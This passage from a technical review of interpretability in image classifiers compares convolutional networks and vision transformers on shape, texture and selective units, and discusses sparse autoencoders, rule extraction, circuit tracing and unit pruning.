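The scores are more than ten times the chance level, so "fail" is too strong. BagNets, convolutional networks that process only small areas of an image at a time, scored only 1.4% to 5.5%, so ResNet-50 does pick up some spatial arrangement.

The two networks trained on labels are also hard to tell apart. The test may have had 72 items, since all of these scores are multiples of 1/72 and nine categories give 72 ordered pairs. If so, ResNet-50 got 12 right and ViT-B/16 got 17, a difference that could easily be chance. The two ViT-B/16 models differ by 39 items, although they have the same basic architecture and similar ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%). Training clearly matters more than architecture here, but the models learned from different pictures and with different objectives, and the test can't separate their effects.

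Doshi and colleagues also altered attention inside DINOv2 while it processed the anagrams. When they let each patch attend only to patches within two steps, the score fell sharply, especially in the middle layers. It changed little when they blocked the nearby patches instead. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels depended less on distant patches. So although a transformer can relate distant parts from its first layer on, it does not necessarily learn to do so.

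The 2026 abstract adds that high-scoring models preserve information about each patch's position into the deeper layers, while attention combines information about the patch's content with context from elsewhere in the image.

In a ResNet-50 and a transformer trained on labels, Geng and colleagues found units that they think detect whole churches and squirrels. In the ResNet-50 that Doshi and colleagues tested, even the last layers represented two pictures of different things made from the same pieces as more alike than two pictures of the same thing made from different pieces. This makes it more likely that such units add up parts without regard to arrangement, but it does not prove it, because a few units that depend on arrangement could exist in a layer dominated by others.

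### How concepts develop with depth

The comparisons so far concern decisions or final layers. Earlier layers need a separate comparison, because a convolutional network can only build up large patterns gradually, whereas a transformer could in principle form complex concepts in its earliest layers.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, looked for such a difference in four transformers with the same architecture but different training, and in ResNet-50. They used CLIP-Dissect to label each unit with one of 20,000 common English words. In the transformers, the units were the 768 outputs of each layer's MLP. They kept only the labels that fitted better than the average for their layer, which left about 320 per transformer layer. They then sorted the words into categories such as colours, textures and objects.

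Colours dominated the first layers of all four transformers and almost disappeared by the last. Textures were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the later ones. ResNet-50 showed the same progression, but its middle layers had more textures and fewer objects than those of the transformers. Training therefore seems to produce the simple stages in transformers too, even though attention allows them to skip those stages.

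The labels also roughly indicate how many units share a concept. In the first layer of the transformer trained on labelled images, 19 units had the label "green". In later layers, most words appeared only once or twice. This is weak evidence against the idea that transformers spread each concept over many units in their later layers. It is weak because each unit gets only its best word, so a unit labelled "fox" that might also respond to ears would not be counted under "ears".

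Other choices limit the comparison. The study keeps only labels that score above their layer's average, which guarantees a similar number of labelled units in every layer, so it can't show that one architecture has clearer units. The transformer trained on labels also learned from ImageNet-21k, which is larger than ResNet-50's training set. CLIP-Dissect's labels vary with the choice of pictures, although this affects broad categories less than single words.

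An older comparison, by Raghu and colleagues in 2021, seemed to suggest the opposite. It found that representations are more uniform across the layers of a transformer than across those of a convolutional network. As Dorszewski and colleagues note, that study measured how similar whole layers were, not which concepts they contained. Both findings can be true because each transformer layer adds its result to a running total. Two neighbouring layers can therefore be nearly identical overall even if the small part that each one adds concerns different concepts.

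The training objective also affects the depth at which selective units are most common. Mohan and Naganoor (2026), in *IRIS*, studied transformer units that respond to lines of a particular orientation. How a model was trained mattered more than any other factor, and models with the same objective had the most such units at a similar relative depth, whatever their size. Deeper layers lost this selectivity as training went on.

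Features can also move between layers during training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a transformer's class token in every layer, at many stages of training. The layer where a feature was easiest to detect often changed early in training, more often towards the input than away from it, and later settled. Comparing "layer 6" of two networks is therefore risky unless both have finished training, and even then comparing all the layers is safer.

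### Concepts shared between models

If two networks learn similar concepts, a single set of features should describe both. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, built a test of this. Each model i has its own encoder and decoder, but all the models share one list of 6,144 features:

z = TopK( W_enc(i) · (x(i) − b(i)) )

x̂(j) = D(j) z, for every model j

At each training step, the researchers encode one model's activations x(i) as feature strengths z, then use z to reconstruct the activations of all the models. The reconstructions will be poor unless feature 500 means roughly the same thing in every model.

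They trained it on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a transformer trained on labelled images. The shared features included colours, dog faces, bolts and animals' open jaws. More than 1,000 features were active almost equally often in all three models.

A feature can be active equally often in each model but on different patches, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often a feature was active in all three models on the same patch. For about the first 100 features, this happened in 50 to 80% of the cases where the feature was active in one model. Over a wider set, the share was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the transformer trained on labels and 34% for SigLIP. The features that contributed most to the reconstructions tended to be the most shared across models.

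Some of this sharing comes from the method, because training rewards features that help reconstruct every model's activations. Only 23 to 38% of the shared features, depending on the model, had a close match in an SAE trained on that model alone. The rest could be common concepts that single-model SAEs miss, or compromises that don't fit any model very well.

A few features were active only in DINOv2, including some for converging lines and some for scenes seen at an angle from the left or right. A feature that responds only to views from the left is selective for viewpoint, though Thasarathan and colleagues link these features to view invariance, which is nearly the opposite. Viewpoint-selective features could help a later layer compensate for the angle, as left-facing and right-facing units do in InceptionV1's dog-head circuit.

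*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2025) also found concepts common to four vision transformers. It treats a concept as a curved region of activation space instead of a direction. Concepts tended to be less semantically organised in models trained with more supervision, which also suggests that training shapes what a transformer represents.

Neither study includes a convolutional network, so neither can show whether ResNet-50 and ViT-Base share concepts. Extending the universal SAE to cover both would be fairly simple. ResNet-50's last layer has 7 by 7 positions and ViT-Base's has 14 by 14 patches, so averaging each 2 by 2 block of patches would make the grids match. Researchers could then check how often a beak feature is active at the same place in both networks.

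### Reliance on shape, texture and colour

A better-known comparison concerns which visual cues the architectures use. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane's outline filled with clock faces. Convolutional networks usually classified the pictures by texture, while people usually classified them by shape. Many later papers concluded that the networks are biased towards texture.

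Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the test favoured this result. The texture filled the background as well as the object and often included parts of the other object's outline. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

Instead, they removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The test used 800 pictures from 16 categories, and 20 people took part. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of the original.

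| | Texture reduced | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | – | – | 65% |
| People | – | – | 76% |

Removing local shape reduced ResNet-50's performance the most, more than removing texture did. Modern training, with no change of architecture, more than doubled the performance it retained without local shape and brought it almost level with ConvNeXtV2. Someone comparing an old ResNet-50 with a new transformer would have wrongly credited this gain to attention. Several other convolutional networks with modern designs, including EfficientNet and MobileNet variants, still depended heavily on local shape.

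The smaller pieces also create more artificial edges, so the editing itself may cause part of the loss. The choice of pictures is unlikely to explain the loss, because Burgert and colleagues mostly used pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence.

The difference between the architectures can disappear when their training data is matched. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested recognition of objects drawn as separate dots or short line segments. Among models trained only on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and transformers 31.2%, not a significant difference. The convolutional networks benefited slightly more from line segments, which show the direction of a contour, but this difference was also not significant at the study's strict threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.016).

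Training for shape does not guarantee sensitivity to arrangement. Doshi and colleagues found that networks trained on pictures with altered textures chose shape over texture much more often, but scored hardly any better on the anagrams. Across all their models, shape preference and anagram scores correlated at 0.64.

None of these tests measures single units. As with changes of viewpoint, different units can support the same class score for different colours. Here are two imaginary units that both have a weight of 0.5 for "church":

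| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Church score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey church | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Red church | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The classifier is perfectly invariant to colour, but neither unit is. Conversely, a network might have a unit that responds equally to churches of any colour and still misclassify red churches, because a barn unit with a large weight also responds to them. Accuracy also doesn't measure gradual changes, since every unit's response could fall by half without changing which class scores highest.

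### The missing comparison of single units

No published study appears to have applied selectivity and invariance scores like those of Madan and colleagues to the units of convolutional networks and transformers with matched training. Tausani and colleagues came close by running their search for varied pictures on both kinds of network, but in the transformer they tested class scores rather than hidden units.

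*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) scores each hidden layer's activity as a whole for invariance and equivariance, in convolutional networks, transformers and other designs. Equivariance is high if a linear transformation can predict the layer's response to a moved or rotated picture from its response to the original. Invariance is high if the same spatial patterns carry that information for both pictures. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, invariance rose from about 0.11 in the early layers to 0.34 in the last, while equivariance fell from about 0.95.

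Training on shifted, rotated and resized pictures raised both scores. In the last layer, invariance rose from about 0.28 to 0.41 and equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62. Researchers who compare networks trained with different picture edits could therefore mistake the effect of those edits for an effect of architecture. Lin and colleagues report that transformers behave differently from convolutional networks, but their method can't show whether any one unit keeps responding to a beak. They chose it because a network can encode position and angle jointly in many units, which is a good reason to report scores for groups of units as well as for single units.

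A suitable experiment could start from the networks that Jiang and colleagues altered. ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T both have 768 final numbers, average over positions and allow both signs, so they avoid several of the problems in VisionLogic's comparison. It could run as follows:

1. Train both designs on the same pictures with the same recipe, once with batch normalisation and once with layer normalisation. Repeat each of the four combinations from several random starts.
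2. Record the final averaged numbers, counting the two signs of each as separate units. Record hidden units in earlier layers too, and train SAEs of the same width and sparsity on both designs.
3. Show every network the same rendered animals and objects, with labelled parts, at known angles and in several colours.
4. Choose the units for each concept on half of the objects. Measure their selectivity, invariance and false alarms on the other half.
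5. Mask each concept and record how far every unit falls, not only whether it crosses a threshold.

Including a plain ViT would also require deciding what to count as a unit, because it has no agreed equivalent of a channel at one position. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) treats each of the 768 numbers in each of the 197 tokens as a separate neuron, which gives 151,296 candidates, and keeps 2,000 of them based on their strongest activations. Counting each channel at each position separately, ResNet-50's last layer has 100,352 candidates (2,048 channels × 49 positions). Sampling the same number of candidates from each network would prevent the larger set from having more chances to contain a good detector.

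To measure how widely a network spreads a concept, the researchers could ask how many units a simple classifier needs to detect beaks with 90% balanced accuracy. An imaginary set of results might look like this:

| | Batch normalisation | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 3 units | 9 units |
| Attention | 4 units | 10 units |

Here, layer normalisation adds six units and attention adds only one. A study that compared only the top left and bottom right cells would find a difference of seven units and could wrongly attribute all of it to attention. Comparing ResNet-50 with ViT-Base has roughly this problem. The repeated training runs help to interpret the difference of one unit. If two networks with the same design but different random starts typically differ by two units, attention has no detectable effect.

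## Using the units to explain and simplify a model

A researcher who has found a unit that detects birds' beaks can use it in three ways. It can help explain a prediction briefly, as one of the few units behind it. It can become part of a simpler model, such as a set of rules that gives the same answers as the network but is easier to follow. Or it can guide pruning, which deletes units the network can do without so that it runs faster or needs less memory. These aims are easy to confuse, but an explanation that mentions one unit still needs the whole network to compute that unit, and a pruned network may be as hard to understand as the original.

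### The fewest units that reproduce a prediction

The current version of VisionLogic aims at short explanations. For each picture, it lists only the selected units, which Geng and colleagues add back, largest contribution first, until the predicted class leads. Here is an example with three classes and three units, with all the constants at zero:

| Unit | Jay | Magpie | Kite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
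| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| C | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 6.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The network classifies the image as a jay. With unit A alone, the magpie leads the jay by 3.5 to 3.0. Adding B puts the kite ahead of the jay by 5.5 to 5.0. The jay leads only after C is added, so the procedure selects all three units. But C alone would have been enough, since it gives the jay 1.5 and the other classes nothing.

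The procedure therefore finds a short list, but not always the shortest. Guaranteeing the shortest would require testing combinations, and ViT-Base's 768 final numbers form about 75 million sets of three. The shortest list may not be the best explanation, because someone told only about unit C would miss A and B, which contribute 5.0 of the jay's 6.5 points.

The ranking also ignores a unit's effect on rival classes. A unit that adds nothing to the jay score but subtracts 3 from the magpie score could decide the outcome, yet would rank near the bottom. Leaving a unit out also means setting its value to zero. Zero is a natural "absent" value in ResNet-50, where a ReLU produces many zeros. In ViT-Base, a unit's value might average 1.5 over all pictures, which would make zero unusual.

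Still, the lists are short, and the same units keep reappearing. In a typical class, 16 of the 95 predicates account for 80% of the selections in ViT-Base, and 23 of 133 do in Swin-T. A person could learn most of what the lists for one class contain by studying a couple of dozen units.

None of this saves computation, because Geng and colleagues run the whole, unchanged network before the selection starts. Finding the matching image regions then adds more computation. Each predicate can require up to 22 blurred copies of the picture, and the slower heatmap method, Score-CAM, runs ResNet-50 once for each of the 2,048 channels in its last layer.

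### Testing the explanations on people

A short explanation is useful only if people learn something about the network from it. Geng and colleagues tested this with 465 online participants, using a design that Colin and colleagues published in 2022. Participants studied pictures together with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new pictures without explanations. They trained in three rounds, with 5, 10 and 15 pictures, and were tested on seven new pictures after each round.

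Each person saw only one kind of explanation. The alternatives to VisionLogic were ACE, which groups similar pieces of images into concepts, and CRAFT, which breaks a layer's activations into concepts. Two other groups saw no concept-based explanations. The utility score compares participants' accuracy with that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

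| Task | VisionLogic's utility | Better than ACE and CRAFT? | Better than the groups without concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Otter or beaver | 1.10 | Yes | Not significantly |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.98 | Not significantly | Not significantly |

Only the first task shows that VisionLogic's explanations helped. In the second, they beat the other two methods but were not clearly better than no concepts, perhaps because the task was too easy to show a benefit. The 18 people who saw VisionLogic's explanations had very similar scores (standard deviation 0.03), which suggests that most scored near the maximum. If so, a utility of 1.10 would mean that people without explanations were already right about 90% of the time. The fox task showed no sign of a benefit, and the overall test for differences between the five groups just missed significance (p = 0.058).

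It is also unclear what helped people with the huskies and wolves. They saw boxes that had passed the blur test, and such boxes often cover much of the picture. Participants might have learned which concept mattered, or just roughly where to look. Boxes from the random search also switch off most predicates, so showing those to another group would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Turning the units into rules

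The March 2025 version of VisionLogic was more ambitious, because it replaced the network's final layer with rules. Geng and colleagues first recorded which predicates were active together in each class's training pictures. If the jays produced two patterns, for instance, the rule might be "(beak and blue wing) or (beak and branch) means jay". Exact patterns like these fit the training pictures but often fail on new ones, so they used a looser method to classify:

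1. For each class, list every predicate that was active in its training pictures, with the most frequent first.
2. For a new picture, keep only the classes whose lists contain all of the picture's active predicates.
3. Average the positions of those predicates in each remaining list, and choose the class with the lowest average.

Suppose the jay's list is beak, branch, blue wing, and the kite's is forked tail, beak, sky, branch. If the beak and branch predicates are active for a picture, the jay scores (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 and the kite scores (2 + 4) / 2 = 3. The jay has the lower score, so the answer is "jay". If a stray sky predicate is also active, this excludes the jay, because its list does not include sky, and the answer changes to "kite" even if the picture shows a jay.

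| Network | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Same answer as the network | True class not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.86% | 57.83% | 62.21% | 83.48% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.76% | 67.30% | 72.10% | 83.77% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.07% | 64.95% | 70.46% | 80.48% |
| Swin-T | 81.47% | 64.56% | 69.67% | 88.64% |

The rules are 23 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50 and 16 points less accurate than ViT-Base. Agreement with the network (fourth column) matters more than accuracy if the rules are to stand in for it, because a good copy should repeat the network's mistakes. The rules give a different answer from ResNet-50 on nearly 38% of pictures, which is too many for the rules to be useful for predicting what the network will do.

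Geng and colleagues suggest correcting for the pictures in the last column whose true class the rules exclude. Dividing ConvNeXt's 67.30% by 83.77% gives about 80%, close to the network's own accuracy. But this correction removes those pictures from the rules' score and not from the network's.

Part of the loss comes from ignoring how far a unit is above its threshold and from replacing its learned weight with a position in a list. The rules are not very simple either. The average class's list has 567 predicates for ResNet-50 and 1,227 for Swin-T, which is 84% of Swin-T's total. When the lists share so many predicates, the answer depends on small differences in rank that nobody could check by eye.

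The rules may be more useful for examining errors. Geng and colleagues altered a picture of a jay in three ways, each of which made ResNet-50 misclassify it. Small pixel changes calculated to fool the network changed the label to "tray", although unit 489, the beak unit, stayed active. Random noise also left the beak unit active but activated many new predicates, and the label became "badger". Pixelation switched off all three of the original predicates, and the label became "black grouse". The wrong labels alone would not show that the beak unit stayed active under the first two changes but not the third.

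Across 1,000 attacked pictures, calculated changes fooled ResNet-50 mainly by activating new predicates (62% of cases) and ViT-Base mainly by switching off the original ones (65%). These causes apply to the rules, and the network itself may have failed for other reasons, because its predictions often differ from those of the rules even on ordinary pictures.

A related method, NeuroLogic, can also build rules from hidden layers. In the January 2025 version, *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, Geng, Xu and colleagues choose a layer, find the units that behave consistently for each class, and turn the units that feed them most strongly into predicates. For ResNet they use the output layer, and one of the resulting rules identifies a dog by its nose, legs and ears. The 2026 ICLR version, *NEUROLOGIC*, extends the method to transformers but validates it on text sentiment,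 so it does not show how well such rules would copy a vision transformer.

### Tracing a prediction through the layers

Rules over the final units don't explain how a network comes to detect a beak. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* attempts to explain every step from pixels to class. It describes the transformer's residual stream at each layer with SAE features, then looks for a *circuit*, a small set of features connected from the first layer to the last. To keep the circuit readable, the researchers average each feature over all tokens, which discards where in the picture the feature was active.

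They estimate how much an earlier feature u matters through a later feature d like this:

importance = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here m is the class score minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the feature's median value over the data set. Suppose a "round fruit" feature has the value 3 and a median of 0.5. If raising it by 1 raises an "apple" feature by 0.4, and raising the apple feature by 1 raises the class score by 0.5, the round fruit feature's importance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.5.

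The search then runs backwards:

1. In the last layer, keep the k features that matter most to the class.
2. In the layer before, keep the k features with the strongest links to those already kept.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

In a ViT-Base circuit for a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers contributed mostly green-colour features. Features for round shapes appeared by layer 6, features for round fruit by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. In a circuit for a tabby cat, features for whiskers and for a cat's eye both contributed strongly to a feature for a cat's face. Each circuit explains a single picture, and the model may use different features for two pictures of the same class, especially in the early layers.

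### What a faithfulness of 94% means

To check a circuit, the researchers set every feature outside it to its median and measure how much of the class score survives:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

If the whole model gives 10, the circuit 8, and the model with every feature at its median 2, the faithfulness is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 75%. On the ViT-Base trained on labels, circuits of SAE features scored 94.1%, circuits of raw neurons 61.4%, and features chosen at random 30.2%. The SAE circuits scored lower on DINOv2 (85.1%) and CLIP (82.3%).

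The 94.1% faithfulness score is the area under a curve, computed on 1,500 ImageNet pictures. The curve covers circuits ranging from no features, through 0.1%, 1% and 10% of them, to all of them, measured against the widest SAE. The published diagrams, such as the one for the apple, show only three features per layer, which is near the small end of that range, so their faithfulness may be well below 94%.

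Some of the advantage of SAE features over neurons comes from sparsity itself. Leaving out features that are already at zero doesn't change the model's output, whereas nearly all of a layer's neurons are nonzero on every picture. The result is good evidence that SAEs concentrate what the model uses into fewer numbers, but not that people understand those numbers.

A circuit can also include an "error" node, which stands for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The researchers suspect that this node plays a significant part at two points in the Granny Smith circuit. Where it does, part of the model's computation remains unexplained.

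The researchers also tested whether the circuit is necessary and whether its links are real. Removing the circuit destroyed 99.6% of the effect on the class score, but removing randomly chosen features destroyed 78.1%, so this test hardly distinguishes a good circuit from a bad one. The test of the links is more informative. Removing a circuit's features from one layer reduced its features in later layers by an average of 54.5%, compared with 35.6% in random circuits.

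Despite its name, the replacement model cannot run in place of the transformer. It computes its links from the transformer's gradients, which takes a few seconds per picture, and it leaves out what attention and the MLPs do, so I would class it as an explanation of the transformer rather than a substitute for it.

### Removing a misleading cue

The circuits can help researchers find misleading features and remove them from a model. Many of ImageNet's freight cars carry graffiti, and the ViT-Base had learned to use graffiti as evidence of a freight car. In the circuit for one such picture, features for graffiti, containers and wheels all fed into the freight-car feature. The researchers removed the graffiti feature from the model, and did the same for one misleading feature in each of six other classes, such as eucalyptus for koalas and bird feeders for hummingbirds.

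They then tested how well the class score separated pictures of the real object from pictures that showed only the misleading cue. The area under the curve, where guessing gives 0.5, rose from 0.854 to 0.904. An existing method that analyses each class's entire training set reached 0.917, so using one feature from one picture per class achieved most of that method's gain.

Overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%, but this is an average over 1,000 classes, so getting every picture of one class wrong would also lower it by only 0.1 points. Accuracy on the seven edited classes, and on others that might use the same features, is a better check for side effects. The researchers also chose classes with known misleading cues and picked out the features by hand, which is easier than discovering an unknown problem.

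### The dispute over selective units

Removing a feature to correct a model assumes that the model relies on that feature. From 2018 to 2020, researchers disagreed about whether models rely on selective units in general.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), by Morcos and colleagues, suggested that a unit's selectivity for a class does not make it important to the network. They removed feature maps one at a time from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The more selective a map was for one class, the less its removal tended to matter, with a correlation of −0.428. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated.

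In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou and colleagues measured how removing units affected each class separately. Some units mattered a great deal to particular classes but little to overall accuracy. As a control, they replaced the units with random mixtures of those units. The original units were more specialised towards individual classes than the mixtures, so the pattern was not just a result of removing something from the layer.

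The two findings are compatible because a large loss of accuracy in one class can have little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose removing a unit lowers one class's accuracy from 80% to 40% and changes nothing else. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the model would make 20 more mistakes in 50,000 pictures, and its overall accuracy would fall by 0.04 percentage points. The scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020 similarly lost most of its ability to recognise ski resorts but little of its overall accuracy when they removed 20 units.

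Accuracy gains on other classes can also hide the damage from removing a unit. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that removing a selective unit can produce such gains, and that the class that loses accuracy is not always the unit's preferred one. The paper also points out that all these experiments, which remove units from a trained network, can show that the network uses a unit but not that it needed to learn such a unit. Another training run might have reached the same accuracy without one.

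Class selectivity also differs from concept selectivity. A unit that reliably detects beaks on every kind of bird is less selective for any one class than a unit that detects jays. So the dispute doesn't settle how much part detectors matter.

Pruning might also remove the units people can understand. Frankle and Bau tested this in 2019 by running Network Dissection on pruned networks. ResNet-50 kept the same number of interpretable units until they had removed more than 90% of its weights, around the point where accuracy began to fall. They removed individual weights rather than whole units, so this does not show that a network would keep its beak detector if whole units were deleted.

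### Choosing units to delete

A common pruning rule deletes the smallest weights first, assuming they matter least. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on three convolutional networks in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, not a unit, which can have many weights. ResNet-50's unit 1890, for example, has 1,000 outgoing weights, one for each class.

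Chen and colleagues ranked the weights by size and by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their weights, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Deleting the largest tenth did damage that retraining could not repair, but in the ResNets the damage came mostly from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. The researchers acknowledge that the overlap figures are unreliable for large networks, because deleting one weight among millions changes accuracy by little more than noise.

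Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, instead judge whole units by their effect on the probability of the correct class. They cut a unit's outgoing connections and measure how that probability changes, using 128 pictures per class. If the change is statistically significant for at least one class, the unit is *critical* when the probability falls on average and *detrimental* when it rises. Otherwise, the unit is *neutral*. The method works from the last layer back to the first, deleting each layer's neutral and detrimental units before testing the next layer.

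In ResNet-50, 65% of units were critical, 27% neutral and 7% detrimental. In a ViT-Base, the shares were 45%, 32% and 23%. The ImageNet tests used only ten classes, so these figures don't establish that more than half of the transformer's units are dispensable. A unit that detects churches would look useless if none of the ten classes were churches. The test is also biased in the other direction. With ten classes and a 5% significance level, a unit that does nothing has about a 40% chance of passing at least one test, if the tests are independent. Bauvin and colleagues accept such errors to protect units that matter to a single class.

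To compare methods, they deleted more and more of each network without any retraining and measured the area under the accuracy curve:

| Order of deletion | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| C-SWAP | 80.3 | 68.1 |
| Same measure of effect, ranked once at the start | 42.3 | 38.5 |
| Smallest weights first | 24.0 | 40.1 |
| Random | 30.8 | 34.2 |

In ResNet-50, deleting the smallest weights first was worse than deleting at random. Unlike the explanation methods, C-SWAP produces a smaller network, but testing a layer of 2,048 units takes about 50 minutes.

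Which units are worth keeping also depends on the task. *TAP-ViTs* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the units of a vision transformer on ten visual tasks and found that, for several pairs of tasks, the patterns of importance had almost nothing in common. The method therefore prunes a separate copy of the model for each device, based on the kinds of images it will process. The score combines how active a unit is, how closely it relates to the model's output and how much it duplicates other units in its layer. The relation to the output gets 80% of the weight.

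DeiT-Base, a transformer similar in size to ViT-Base, reached 88.2% accuracy on a smaller version of ImageNet after being pruned to 70% of its parameters, up from 85.4% before pruning. Pruning alone probably did not cause this improvement, because Wang and colleagues also briefly retrained each pruned copy on pictures chosen to match its device, which had to handle only a tenth of the classes. Giving the full model the same retraining would show how much the pruning contributed.

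### Why removing one unit at a time can mislead

When several units carry the same information, a test that removes them singly can miss all of them. Units 170 and 1878 in ResNet-50 both respond to fox's ears. Suppose that each adds 2 to the fox score and that the closest rival has 1.5:

| Units removed | Fox score | Rival's score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.5 | Fox |
| 170 | 2 | 1.5 | Fox |
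| 1878 | 2 | 1.5 | Fox |
| Both | 0 | 1.5 | Rival |

If two units detect a fox's ears and removing either one alone doesn't change the network's answer, a researcher who recorded only accuracy would conclude that the network doesn't need the ears. Removing both units shows that it depends on them completely. Recording the fox score would help, since it falls by half when either unit is removed. But redundancy can go unnoticed even in the score if a later layer responds fully to either unit alone.

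A method that ranks all the units once and deletes the lowest can therefore delete both copies. C-SWAP is less likely to do this, because deleting one copy makes the other critical. This may be why it did so much better than the version that used the same measure but ranked the units only once. That version's results also varied a lot between runs, so unstable rankings could account for part of the gap.

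A duplication penalty like the one in TAP-ViTs does not solve the problem by itself. Two identical units get the same penalty, so both may fall below the cut-off if the method computes the scores only once.

If transformers do spread each concept over more units than convolutional networks, removing one unit at a time will make the transformers' concepts look less important, even when both kinds of network rely equally on a feature such as a beak. A fairer test would mask the beak in each image, find every unit whose value falls substantially, and remove those units together. Removing equally large groups of other units with similar activity would show how much damage to expect from the deletion alone.

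### Pruning by invariance

These pruning methods score units by activity, weight size or effect on the output, measured on ordinary photographs. None of them tests whether a unit keeps responding when an object turns or changes colour. If most of the photographs show birds from the side, a unit that detects beaks only in profile could score as well as one that detects them from every angle. Adding a measure of invariance to the score might produce a small network that works better on unusual views.

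Invariance could not be the only criterion for choosing which units to delete, because it would keep units that are always off. A score that also requires selectivity, such as Madan and colleagues' specialization, would remove those units, but it could also remove units that more invariant ones depend on. For example, deleting InceptionV1's left-facing and right-facing units because of their low invariance would destroy the more invariant dog-head unit they feed. The criterion therefore makes more sense for the final layer, where no later unit depends on the ones deleted.

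An experiment could prune two copies of the same network to the same size, choosing which units to keep in the first copy by their effect on the output alone, and in the second by both their effect and their invariance. It could then test how well each copy classifies objects from familiar angles and from angles missing from the pictures used for pruning. If the second copy did better only on the missing angles, invariance would be a useful guide to which units to keep. If the two copies did equally well, the network's tolerance to viewpoint would probably come from combinations of units, which scoring each unit separately would miss.
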